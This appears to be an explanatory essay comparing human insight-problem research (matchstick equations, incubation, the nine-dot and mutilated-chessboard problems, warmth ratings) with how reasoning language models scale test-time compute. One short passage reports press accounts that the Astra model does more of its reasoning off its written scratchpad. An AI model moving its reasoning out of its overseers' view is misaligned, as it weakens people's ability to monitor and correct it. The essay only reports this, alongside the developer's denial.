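# Insight problems, incubation and the limits of scaling test-time reasoning

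## What insight problems, incubation and test-time reasoning are

An insight problem is a problem whose usual first reading blocks the solution, so that solving it normally requires seeing it differently. Gestalt psychologists brought such problems into the laboratory in the 1920s. One of the simplest in use today is a false equation in matchsticks:

IV = III + III

One puzzle uses sticks to form the false equation IV = III + III, and the task is to make it true by moving a single stick. The solver may not throw the stick away, and a slanted stick may not stand for the numeral I. The answer is to move the upright stick from the left of the V to the right, which gives VI = III + III. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) gave this puzzle and harder ones like it to students in Hamburg, who needed a median of 40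 seconds to solve puzzles of this easy type.

Anyone who can read Roman numerals knows enough to solve the puzzle. It is hard because people learn in school that they can't change a number in an equation, such as turning a four into a six, without also changing the other side. Knoblich and colleagues call this rule the value constraint, and a solver who follows it has no useful move.

The two ways of reading the equation are two representations. A representation is how a solver encodes a problem's elements, the allowed moves and what counts as a solution. In the school representation, the element on the left is the number four, and the moves are calculations. In the useful representation, it is a V with a stick beside it, and the solver can move the stick. Restructuring is a change of representation that makes new moves or solutions available.

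Before restructuring the problem, a solver may persist with a misleading idea, for instance by looking for a calculation that balances the two sides. This persistence is called fixation when it blocks better ideas. A solver who has no further idea what to try has reached an impasse. Knoblich and colleagues describe a typical course in which the solver explores the approaches that experience suggests, gets stuck, stops doing anything visible, and sometimes has a new idea, after which the solution follows quickly. The solution often comes with a feeling of sudden, certain understanding, called the Aha experience. This feeling is separate from restructuring, because a person could change the representation and feel little, or feel certain about a wrong answer.

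People can reach an impasse on problems they are able to solve. Knoblich and colleagues explain this by arguing that past experience determines how a person first represents a problem, bringing to mind knowledge that worked on similar-looking problems. This knowledge sets the range of solutions the person considers, and if that range contains no solution, searching it further won't help. Whether something is an insight problem therefore depends on the solver. The matchstick equation is one for somebody fresh from school algebra but hardly one for somebody who did three of them yesterday. It may not be one for a language model either, since the puzzle and its answer may have been in the model's training text.

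Solving a problem involves discovery, which is finding a workable strategy, and execution, which is carrying it through to a full solution. In the matchstick puzzle, nearly all the difficulty lies in discovery, since execution takes one movement of the hand. Multiplying 4,817 by 3,962 on paper is hard because of execution, since people who learned the method know what to do and make their mistakes while carrying it out. Hard problems in mathematics and programming usually demand a good deal of both, so when extra effort helps, it is not obvious which part it improved.

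### The incubation experiment

People sometimes get past an impasse after setting the problem aside. This is called incubation, a term from the English social scientist Graham Wallas, who in 1926 divided creative work into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. In his account, the person does no conscious work on the problem during incubation, and illumination is when the idea arrives. Wallas drew on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had described four such episodes from his own career.

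Stories of this kind are weak evidence. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, and that some of the most frequently cited anecdotes, including Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring in a dream, are false. Even an accurate story wouldn't show that the break helped. Someone who fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday has worked on the problem on both days, and a second unbroken hour on Monday might have worked just as well.

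Experimenters therefore hold working time equal, to separate the benefit of a break from the benefit of more time on the problem. In the standard design, as Gilhooly sets it out, participants work on the problem for a fixed preparation time. The experimenter then moves them to an unrelated filler task, such as anagrams, for a fixed period, after which they return to the problem for another fixed time. A control group works on the same problem without a break for the same total working time. If the break group works for ten minutes, does anagrams for five and works for ten more, the control group works for twenty minutes straight. The incubation effect is the gain in solutions after a break, compared with the same working time without one.

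The filler task is meant to stop participants from thinking about the problem during the break, which might give them working time that the control group lacks. A careful experimenter compares their performance on the filler with that of people who do only the filler, because a worse score would suggest that their attention was elsewhere. Gilhooly notes that nobody seems to have made this comparison until a few years before he was writing. Some experimenters put the break at the start, so that participants read the problem and do the filler before they begin working on it. A break there cannot help by letting a bad idea fade, because no idea has had time to take hold.

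*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes Silveira's experiment with the cheap necklace problem. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15 cents. The natural plan is to join the chains end to end, which takes four links and 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to connect the other three chains. Silveira let participants work until they reached an impasse, and thirteen minutes later interrupted them with a short questionnaire. A control group then resumed work at once, while another group took a four-hour break before returning to the same sheet of paper. The break led to more solutions, though participants could have kept thinking about the problem during those four hours. Across the experimental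 literature, the average benefit of incubation is modest, about 0.39 standard deviations according to *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024).

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. If it must answer a hard question outright, it has to commit to an answer from the first token. If it first writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can use each step to predict the next, and the text serves as a working memory. IEEE Spectrum recounts that prompting alone, by getting models to write a chain of thought, significantly raised their performance on maths and logic problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in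 LLMs*, warns against expecting such models to reason literally as people do.

The training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an influential recipe. Its model R1-Zero wrote sixteen attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, along with a separate reward for keeping to the required format. Leaving format aside, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The procedure then measures each attempt's reward $r_i$ against the whole group:

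$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The chain of thought itself is not graded. Raschka notes that DeepSeek's researchers tried using it as a training signal and found that it did not help.

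Under this formula, if all sixteen attempts at an insight problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training can make a rare good approach common, but only if the approach turns up at least once or the model learns it from other problems.

R1-Zero's reasoning chains grew steadily longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that gain came abruptly late in training, when DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 and both the scores and the chain lengths jumped. A sudden gain can therefore result simply from raising a length limit.

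DeepSeek-AI also printed a chain in which the model, partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." This is weak evidence of an insight, because in the extract the model then returns to the original equation and begins by squaring both sides, as it had the first time. A more neutral term is mid-chain shift, meaning a point in a chain of thought where the model drops one approach for another. Such shifts are visible in the text, but deciding whether any of them amounts to restructuring requires separate evidence.

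A model's written chain of thought may be an incomplete record of its reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra does more of its thinking off the written scratchpad than earlier models. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but says it did not intend the change and denies that the thinking has moved into a hidden layer. A count of shifts in written chains may therefore miss some.

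### Two ways to spend more computation

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Users can often choose how much it uses. For example, OpenAI lists six effort settings for one of its recent models, from "none" to "max".

One way to use more test-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning. The model keeps everything it has written in view, so it can build on partial results and revisit mistakes, but a misleading start also stays in view. Extra length does not always help. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the early reasoning models improved only up to about the chain lengths they had seen in training, and that developers learned to get past this limit only within the previous year, perhaps only in some domains.

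The other way is to make many attempts and choose among them. A restart is a new attempt that does not see the text of earlier attempts. With enough restarts, a rare idea is likely to appear. An approach that occurs to the model once in a hundred attempts will probably turn up within three hundred, but a person or program still has to recognise it. Taking the most common answer among sixteen attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. On an insight problem the same vote could do harm, because the misleading reading is by definition the usual one and most attempts may share it. A checker that recognises a right answer on sight avoids this, but such a checker is trivial only for some problems, such as matchstick equations, and not for most. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, had a model write eight programs for each of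 456 competition problems and then judge its own work. At least one of the eight was correct on about 54% of the problems, while the model's own choice was correct on about 48%.

Many systems mix the two. Zhang and colleagues also let the model repeatedly criticise and revise its program. With a budget of about 160,000 tokens per problem, revision solved roughly 49% of the problems and separate attempts solved 45%. Running sixteen series of revisions in parallel solved 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem. Attempts can also exchange findings while they run, as in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), where the agents wrote to a shared directory. These attempts are not strictly restarts, since each can read what the others have found.

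### What the comparison asks

A person who moves the stick after a minute of puzzlement, or who sees how to join the necklace after a break spent on anagrams, has received no new information in the meantime. They succeed by using the same knowledge differently. A trained model is in a comparable position. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it answers, so unless it can search the web or run programs, it has only the question and what it already knows. The question is whether more test-time compute can help a model the way a change of view or a break helps a person, on problems where the first reading is the obstacle.

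The incubation experiment keeps working time equal, which suggests that a fair test of restarts should keep computation equal. Ten restarts should be compared with one chain, or one series of revisions, that uses as many tokens as all ten together. Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison at 160,000 tokens on competition programming, but those problems require a great deal of execution as well as discovery. A model that revises also gets a critique of its last attempt, which a person at an impasse does not.

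An incubation break has no obvious counterpart in test-time reasoning. A model computes nothing between two attempts, so no unconscious work can happen then. A restart does provide a kind of forgetting, since the misleading start is no longer in the model's context. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a break if breaks help people mainly because bad ideas fade, but a poor one if they help because the mind keeps working unconsciously. Even the forgetting may be incomplete, because the new attempt applies the same weights to the same problem. If the misleading interpretation comes from training rather than from an unlucky opening line, the model will probably arrive at it again.

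Whether the gain from extra compute would come suddenly depends on what one measures. A single attempt may make no progress for thousands of tokens and then finish within a few lines. A score averages over many problems, so it rises smoothly if each problem becomes solvable abruptly but at a different budget. Extra compute would produce a discontinuous jump, meaning a gain in ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted, only if many problems became solvable at about the same budget.

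## How people change the way they represent a problem

A theory of insight has to explain both why people first miss the right idea and how they later find it. Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, proposed an explanation in 1992. In 1999 he, Günther Knoblich and two colleagues used it to make precise predictions about matchstick puzzles. Psychologists call this representational change theory. Its main rival, progress monitoring, attributes the difficulty to how people choose their next move and gives prior knowledge a smaller role.

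### Constraints and chunks

According to representational change theory, people first represent a problem using past experience, and they reach an impasse if that representation contains no solution. Knoblich and colleagues argue that repeated failure then changes the representation through constraint relaxation or chunk decomposition, without the solver deciding to change it.

Constraint relaxation means dropping a constraint, which is a piece of knowledge about what may count as a solution. For example, people normally assume that opening a door shouldn't destroy it. Someone who needs to get through a locked door in an emergency and has no key will get nowhere while they hold that assumption. Dropping it doesn't open the door, but it leads them to look for an axe instead of a key.

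A chunk is a pattern that a person has learned through practice to see as a single thing. Decomposition means seeing its parts again. The numeral VII is a loose chunk because V and I are also numerals, so a reader can easily pick them out. The numeral X is a tight chunk because it consists of two slanted sticks, which have no arithmetic meaning on their own.

Both ideas lead to predictions about difficulty. Loose chunks should come apart before tight ones. Constraints should give way more easily when they have a narrow scope, meaning that little else in the representation has to change when they go. Knoblich and colleagues identified three constraints that people bring from school arithmetic to matchstick puzzles. In order of widening scope, they are:

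- the value constraint, the rule against changing a number on its own
- the operator constraint, that nobody may simply alter a plus, minus or equals sign
- the tautology constraint, that an equation should state a calculation, so that something like III = III = III is pointless

The changes should also last. Once a person has accepted that a plus sign can become an equals sign, they shouldn't have to rediscover it on the next puzzle.

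### The matchstick experiments

In the opening puzzle, IV = III + III, the solver only has to relax the value constraint and break up the loose chunk IV. Three other puzzles look similar and also need a single move, but people find them harder.

In IV = III − I, the solver takes one stick from the equals sign and lays it on the minus sign, which gives IV − III = I. The numbers stay the same and the two signs change places, so the solver has to relax the operator constraint.

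To solve III = III + III, the solver turns the upright stick of the plus sign to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. This breaks the operator constraint, and it also breaks the tautology constraint because the result is not a calculation.

In XI = III + III, the solver slides one stick of the X to make a V, which gives VI = III + III. As in the easy puzzle, this move changes a number, but here the solver has to take apart a tight chunk. Comparing the two puzzles therefore shows the effect of chunks when the constraint stays the same.

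Twenty students in Hamburg each worked through two sets of six puzzles, with five minutes for each puzzle. Every set contained puzzles of all four kinds. If a student ran out of time, the experimenter gave the solution. The table shows the median time for each kind, with each failure counted as five minutes.

| Example | Solution | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
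| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | 40 s | 33 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 s | 42 s |
| IV = III − I | IV − III = I | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |

In the first set, the results for the different kinds of puzzle followed the predicted order. The median for the tautology was at the limit, which means that about half the students never found it. In the second set, which had new puzzles of the same kinds, the differences between the kinds were no longer significant.

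Since the first set contained only one or two puzzles of each kind, the order of difficulty might have been peculiar to those puzzles. Knoblich and colleagues therefore gave new examples to 38 people in Munich. The median solution time was 43 seconds for the easy kind, 104 for the kind with the X, and 126 for the kind that needs a change of sign. The median for the tautologies again reached the time limit.

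Knoblich and colleagues next tested whether people improved so much between the two sets simply because they recognised similar-looking puzzles. They gave 78 students in Chicago a first set of puzzles and then divided them into four groups. One group got the same puzzles again, another got the same numerals in a different order, a third got the same layout with different numerals, and the last got new numerals in a new layout. The share of puzzles solved rose from 66% in the first set to 96% in the second, with little difference between the groups. Similarity helped a little with speed. On the tautologies, the median time in the second set was 6 seconds for students who saw the same puzzle again and 19 seconds for those who saw a completely new one, both far below 300 seconds.

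In the second set, the students solved the hardest kinds faster than the easy kind, although the theory implies only that they should become equally easy. Knoblich and colleagues offer explanations after the fact, for instance that the matching numerals made the tautologies easy to spot.

A more important limit of the transfer results is that students who failed heard the answer, and many failed on the hardest puzzles. Their later success shows that one missing idea had blocked them and that they could use it as soon as they had it. It is weaker evidence about whether a change of representation lasts when solvers reach it on their own.

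The last of the four experiments gives the best evidence that constraints and chunks are separate obstacles. Knoblich and colleagues reversed the puzzles, so that the false equation already had the form of a tautology. For example, VI = III = III becomes true if the solver turns one stick of the second equals sign upright, giving VI = III + III. Making an ordinary sum breaks no rule of school arithmetic, so these puzzles should be easy. A reversed puzzle that needs a change to an X, such as XI = VI = VI, should stay hard, because the X is as tight a chunk as before.

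Of 34 students in Hamburg and Munich, 18 started with ordinary puzzles and 16 with reversed ones. In the first group, 61% solved the tautology, and everyone in the second group solved its reversed form. On the puzzles with an X, the groups solved 61% and 69%, which is not a significant difference. The students who had started with reversed puzzles later solved the ordinary tautology in a median of 11 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for the students who had started with ordinary puzzles. The two groups took about the same time on the easy kind of puzzle, so the students who started with reversed puzzles had not just become better at matchstick puzzles in general.

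These results also count against an older idea, that people get stuck because each failed attempt makes them more likely to repeat it. If that were the full explanation, a solver would need a break or a new hint to get unstuck. Yet many of the students got unstuck without a break during the puzzle or any change in the display.

### Where solvers look

Solving times don't show what people do while they are stuck, so researchers in Chicago, two of them from the matchstick team, recorded the eye movements of 24 students. Twenty-three of the students solved IV = III + III, 18 solved XI = III + III and only 9 solved III = III + III.

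People at an impasse have nothing to try, so they would be expected to stare. The students did look longer at each point on the two hard puzzles than on the easy one. In the first third of each attempt, their longer fixations fell mostly on the numbers and rarely on the plus and equals signs, as expected if they assumed that only numbers can change. On the tautology, the nine students who succeeded looked more and more at the signs and spent the last third of their time mostly on them. The fifteen who failed never made this shift. On XI = III + III, only the successful students turned to the XI in the last third.

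This evidence is closer to a record of restructuring than solving times can be, but it doesn't show whether the student looked at the plus sign before or after having the idea. The last third of a successful attempt includes the moment when the student finds the answer, so the idea may have come first and led the student to look there.

Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, recount an experiment by Grant and Spivey on a different problem. The solver has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Grant and Spivey first found that people who solved the problem had looked longer at the skin in a sketch of the problem. They then made the skin flicker slightly for some participants and the tumour for others. The solution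 rate rose strongly when the skin flickered. Attention can therefore help bring about an idea, at least in this problem.

In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) question the theory's claim that failure can relax a constraint. They object that the equation still looks like an equation, so seeing it should keep reviving the knowledge that failure is supposed to suppress. Something would also have to restore that knowledge later, or people who solved a tautology would become worse at ordinary arithmetic. Even if failure suppresses the unhelpful knowledge, the theory doesn't explain why the right knowledge replaces it.

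### Moves that look like progress

Ormerod and MacGregor have their own theory to defend, which they developed with Edward Chronicle and published in 2001. It grew out of the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to connect a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen.

In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to a point one step past the last dot. The second runs diagonally down and to the left, through the middle dot of the right column and the middle dot of the bottom row, to a point one step below the left column. The third runs straight up the left column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre dot to the bottom right dot.

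Between 0 and 10% of people usually solve the nine-dot problem, according to Öllinger and Goel. The Gestalt psychologists' traditional explanation is that people see the dots as a square and don't think of drawing outside it. Solving the problem would then resemble constraint relaxation, with the edge of the square as the constraint.

On the progress-monitoring account, people don't need such a constraint to fail. They choose the line that crosses out the most dots and check whether it is good enough. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Modelling insight*, give the standard for this check:

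$$\text{criterion} = \frac{\text{dots left}}{\text{lines left}}$$

At the start, nine dots and four lines give a criterion of 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top row crosses out three dots, which meets it. That leaves six dots and three lines, so the next line needs to cross two. A line down the right side crosses two more, and so does a line back along the bottom. The solver then has one line left for two dots, the centre and the middle of the left side, and no line from the bottom left corner passes through both.

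After three satisfactory lines, the solver finds out only at the end that the plan doesn't work. The correct solution crosses out three dots, then two, two and two. Its first three lines cross out as many dots as those of the failed attempt, so counting dots gives the solver no reason to prefer it. Many other routes inside the square look just as good, and people can try them for a long time. They start to look for new kinds of move only after criterion failure, the theory's term for running out of moves that meet the criterion.

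This leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from the Gestalt explanation. Suppose the experimenter draws the first line for the solver. If the edge of the square is the obstacle, a line that goes beyond it should be a strong hint. If the obstacle is that bad plans look good for too long, a line inside the square could help more, as long as it makes the plan fail sooner. For example, a first line from corner to corner through the centre crosses out three dots, and a second line along a side takes two more. After that, no line inside the square takes more than one of the remaining four dots, and the criterion is two, so the solver meets the failure at the third line instead of the fourth.

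Ormerod and colleagues report that, as progress monitoring predicts, more people solved the problem after a first line inside the square than after one that extended beyond it. Weisberg and Alba (1981) had also found that a line beyond the square didn't help. Visual hints failed too, in three further experiments in *When insight just won't come* (Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor, 2001). These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the edge of the square is the main obstacle, but they don't show that it is no obstacle. Kershaw and Ohlsson (2004) concluded from their experiments that at least three things have to combine to make the problem so hard: how people see the dots, what they assume about the goal, and the load on memory of planning several lines ahead.

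Ormerod and colleagues also wrote a computer model of the theory in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought. At first the model searches only lines between dots and picks the one that crosses out the most dots. After criterion failure, it compares the best lines it has drawn, finds what they have in common, such as their length, and uses this to extend a line to a point where there is no dot.

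In batches of 50 runs the model solved the problem less than 5% of the time, about as often as people do. When the researchers added four dots so that every turning point lay on a dot, it succeeded within two runs. The modellers also say its occasional solutions demonstrate the Aha experience, which stretches the term, since a program can find a solution without any feeling of certainty. A more serious gap is that the programmers wrote the model's initial representation by hand, so it cannot explain why people see the problem one way and not another, which is the question that representational change theory tries to answer.

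### Large numbers in small equations

Ormerod and MacGregor extended the debate to matchstick equations. They concede that progress monitoring explains little about why some of these puzzles are harder than others at the outset. But it does predict where people will look. If solvers choose the move that seems to bring the two sides of the equation closest together, a single very large number should attract them, because changing it seems to offer the most progress.

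In one experiment, 133 adults at university open days each had five minutes to correct one false equation made of sticks. Some got II = II + II. Turning the upright stick of the plus sign to horizontal gives II = II = II, and 12% found this solution. Others got II = LI − II, where LI is 51. Moving the foot of the L to the minus sign turns the L into an I and the minus sign into an equals sign. This also gives II = II = II, and 62% found it.

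According to representational change theory, the puzzle with LI should be no easier than II = II + II, because its solver has to relax the value constraint as well as the other two and break up an L, which is as tight a chunk as an X. The theory therefore does not predict the effect of the large number. But the puzzles also differ in that someone trying to reduce 51 can reach the tautology by accident, while someone working on II = II + II first has to think of changing the plus sign.

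The same experiment supports representational change theory on another point. Ormerod and MacGregor also reversed the puzzle, so that people started from a tautology, such as IV = II = II, and had to turn it into an ordinary sum. 72% solved this version, against 12% for the usual version, II = II + II, where the solution is the tautology. With large numbers the gap narrowed to 77% against 62%. People's knowledge of equations evidently made the tautology hard to find, and a large, conspicuous number helped them find it anyway.

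In a smaller experiment, they gave 121 people puzzles that needed no tautology, and the results were similarly mixed. People did better when the move broke up a loose chunk than when it broke up a tight one, as Knoblich and colleagues would expect. They also did better when the numbers were large. For tight chunks, the solution rate was roughly 40% with small numbers and 77% with large ones. Ormerod and MacGregor point out that the tight chunk was a plus sign in one of these puzzles and a numeral in the other, so number size was not the only difference between them.

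### Searching for a new representation

Neither theory explains in much detail where a new representation comes from. The most useful example is the mutilated chessboard problem, which Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied in 1990. The board is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it.

Most people begin by laying dominoes, on paper or in their heads. This is search within a representation whose elements are squares and dominoes. A move places a domino, and the goal is a full board. Simon and Allen Newell had written a program for this kind of search, the General Problem Solver, which compares the current state with the goal and picks moves that reduce the difference. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) contrasts insight problems with the "move problems" for which that program offered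 a theory.

On the chessboard, such a search is almost endless. The intact board has nearly 13 million different coverings, and every attempt to cover the mutilated one fails near the end, in a slightly different place. No number of failures proves that the next attempt will fail too. Automated search has the same difficulty.

The solution is short once the solver pays attention to colour. Adjacent squares have different colours, so each domino covers one white square and one black one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if the missing corners are white, the board has 30 white squares and 32 black, and the dominoes cannot cover it. This parity argument rules out every arrangement at once.

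To find the argument, a solver has to search for a different representation, one based on the colours of the squares rather than the positions of the dominoes. Kaplan and Simon proposed that people do this by noticing invariants, which are features that stay the same from one attempt to the next. Here, whenever an attempt ends with two squares uncovered, those squares are the same colour. A person who notices this has a reason to ask about colour. Kaplan and Simon don't claim that the method always works, since a person may notice an irrelevant invariant, but they call it "a vast improvement over blind trial and error search."

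If they are right, cues that draw attention to the alternation of squares should help. Very few people solved the original puzzle, but Öllinger and Goel report that it became significantly easier in the "bread and butter" version, which marks neighbouring squares with those two words. The words remind people that every domino covers one square of each kind, which a bare grid does not show.

Prior knowledge can help people in the same way as a cue. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better on the puzzle than other people, though with a weaker Aha experience, apparently because their experience with chessboards put them close to the useful representation from the start. Experience with arithmetic makes matchstick puzzles harder, so prior knowledge can help or hinder depending on which representation it brings up first.

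Kaplan and Simon think that the first representation of a problem leaves something out, and that people consciously search for the missing feature. Ohlsson and Knoblich think that the first representation contains something misleading, which people drop without consciously deciding to. Both accounts may be right about their own puzzles, since the chessboard fits the idea of a missing feature and the matchstick puzzles fit the idea of a misleading one.

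Kaplan and Simon's work on the chessboard also gives a better account of how failed attempts help. It treats them as data in which a solver can find a pattern, whereas in representational change theory repeated failure mainly makes a solver ready for something new. The nine-dot model of Ormerod and colleagues similarly compares its earlier lines after criterion failure. In both accounts, the first, fruitless search produces the material for the next representation, so it matters whether a solver remembers the failed attempts and can compare them.

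### Putting the accounts together

Each theory explains things that the other does not, so several psychologists have tried to combine them. In the usual combination, which Öllinger and Goel outline, a person searches within the first representation, reaches an impasse, changes the representation, and then searches within the new one using the same ordinary methods. The combined theory implies that changing the representation may not be enough, because a solver who has the crucial idea can still fail if the new representation allows a great many moves.

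*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tests this implication. In Katona's puzzle, 16 matchsticks form five equal squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares. Four separate squares need 16 sticks, so no two squares in the solution can share a stick.

The 168 participants worked under conditions that varied whether they got a hint that narrowed the initial search and a hint that helped them change the representation. Either hint alone had little effect on how many people solved the puzzle, but both together raised the number significantly. The researchers conclude that the initial set of moves can be so large that people never exhaust it, so they never reach an impasse and have no reason to change the representation. People who do change it can still get lost in the search that follows. An experimenter who gave only the hint about representation would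 have wrongly concluded that representation is irrelevant to the puzzle.

Researchers have disagreed more directly about the eight-coin problem. Eight coins lie on a table, and the solver has to move two of them so that every coin touches exactly three others. This is impossible if all the coins stay flat on the table, so the solver has to place two coins on top of others.

Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle explained in 2002 why some versions of the coin problem are harder than others: only some starting layouts allow flat moves that seem to make progress. Öllinger, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive mechanisms of insight*, made six new versions and found two other sources of difficulty. People have to drop the assumption that the solution is flat, and they have to break up the groups they see the coins in. Öllinger and colleagues also analysed individual moves and found that people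 chose them based on how they saw the layout rather than by the search rule in the progress-monitoring account.

A later experiment with 128 students at the University of Surrey casts doubt on part of this. In some of their layouts, Öllinger and colleagues had tilted one coin on the edge of another as a hint to think in three dimensions. But a tilted coin visibly doesn't touch three others, so it also shows the solver which coin to move first. In the Surrey experiment, some students saw a tilted coin and others saw one stacked flush on another. Both hints reveal the third dimension, but students solved the problem more often with the tilted coin and were more likely to move it first. At least some of the benefit that seemed to come from relaxing a constraint therefore came from narrowing the search.

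That experiment also produced some evidence against progress monitoring. Whether the layout offered tempting flat moves made a difference only in combination with the type of hint.

The results suggest that prior knowledge better explains which matchstick puzzles are hard and why the obstacle disappears after one encounter. Progress monitoring better explains which move people try next and how they do on the nine-dot problem, where they bring little special knowledge. The two theories disagree most about hints, but evidence from hints is hard to interpret because almost any hint that changes how a person sees a problem also reduces the number of moves left to try.

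Experiments would not reveal how much computation a combined theory requires. Wareham (2017), in *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, formalized the extended theory and proved that it is intractable in general. Roughly, this means that no procedure can be quick on every problem the theory covers, because the work grows too fast as problems get larger.

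The proof concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with students solving matchstick equations in seconds. But the theory cannot explain why people succeed unless it also specifies what limits the amount of computation. Psychologists had suggested several such limits, and Wareham proved that some of their suggestions were incomplete. He also identified sets of restrictions under which the theory's procedure runs quickly. Human insight may therefore be possible partly because people consider few alternative representations.

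## Whether the change is sudden, and whether the Aha feeling can be trusted

A sudden solution, a sudden change of representation and a sudden feeling can occur separately, though accounts of insight often treat them as one event. A student working on III = III + III might begin to suspect the plus sign early, try moves with it for a minute, and only then see that turning one stick makes a second equals sign. The answer comes in an instant, but the change of representation behind it took longer, and the student may feel astonished or merely relieved. Ohlsson suggested in 1992 that whole solutions only seem to arrive suddenly, because people cannot observe most of their own thinking. If he is right, the feeling is a poor guide to when the representation changed, and experimenters have to measure the two separately.

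### Warmth ratings

In 1986 Janet Metcalfe asked people working on insight problems and anagrams to rate every ten seconds how "warm" they were, meaning how close they felt to a solution. On 78% of the problems they solved, the rating rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the answer came. People more often reported getting gradually warmer before wrong answers.

Metcalfe had not tested routine problems for comparison, so flat ratings might have been typical of all problem solving. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, therefore gave students both insight problems and exercises from a school algebra book. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake on day 60, and the student has to say when they covered half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, students rated how close they felt to a solution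 by marking a line that ran from cold to hot.

In the last minute before a correct answer, the marks for algebra moved gradually towards the hot end, while the marks for insight problems moved little until the answer came. To put a number on the difference, Metcalfe and Wiebe in effect paired each algebra problem that a student had solved with each insight problem that the same student had solved. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which warmth rose more on the algebra problem, and $D$ the number in which it rose more on the insight problem, then

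$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The average over 39 students was 0.35 for the rise per unit of time and 0.32 for the rise regardless of time taken. A value of 0.35 means that algebra had the steeper rise in about two pairs out of three. Another experiment, with 19 people, replaced algebra with many-step puzzles such as moving discs between pegs, and the values were 0.26 and 0.23.

So the difference between the curves is a tendency, with many exceptions. The choice of problems also contributed to this difference. Metcalfe and Wiebe had dropped problems that people in earlier experiments described as a grind, and for the algebra comparison they picked insight problems that needed little work beyond the one idea. Without intermediate steps, solvers have no progress to report as rising warmth.

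The students were also bad at predicting their own success on insight problems. Before starting, they ranked five problems by how likely they were to solve them. The rankings predicted success moderately well for algebra (a correlation of 0.40) and hardly at all for insight problems (0.08). The students expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, and expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%. The insight problems did differ consistently in difficulty. Ranking them by how many students had solved each one predicted an individual's success with a correlation of 0.77, much better than the student's own ranking did.

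Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed that a problem counts as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth ratings (how close they feel to the solution) stay flat and then jump. This definition allows for differences between solvers, but it depends on what they notice about their progress, and a solver's representation of the problem could change without the solver noticing.

### Timing the change itself

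To measure the change itself rather than the feeling, researchers have to test repeatedly how a solver sees the problem. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019) reviews several attempts. In 1994 Francis Durso and two colleagues had people repeatedly rate how closely pairs of words were related while they worked on a word puzzle. On average, people rated the pairs that mattered for the solution as more closely related as they approached it. Durso's team compared insight to dynamite, where "a long fuse warns of the impending reorganization."

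Averaging solvers' ratings can make sudden changes look gradual. If ten solvers each change their view in an instant, one in each tenth of the working time, the average rises steadily. Cushen and Wiley (2012) therefore looked at each solver's ratings separately, in a puzzle where moving three circles turns a triangle upside down. They classed 68% of the patterns as sudden and 32% as gradual. A similar study with magic tricks found that 14% were sudden and 10% gradual, while most fitted neither description.

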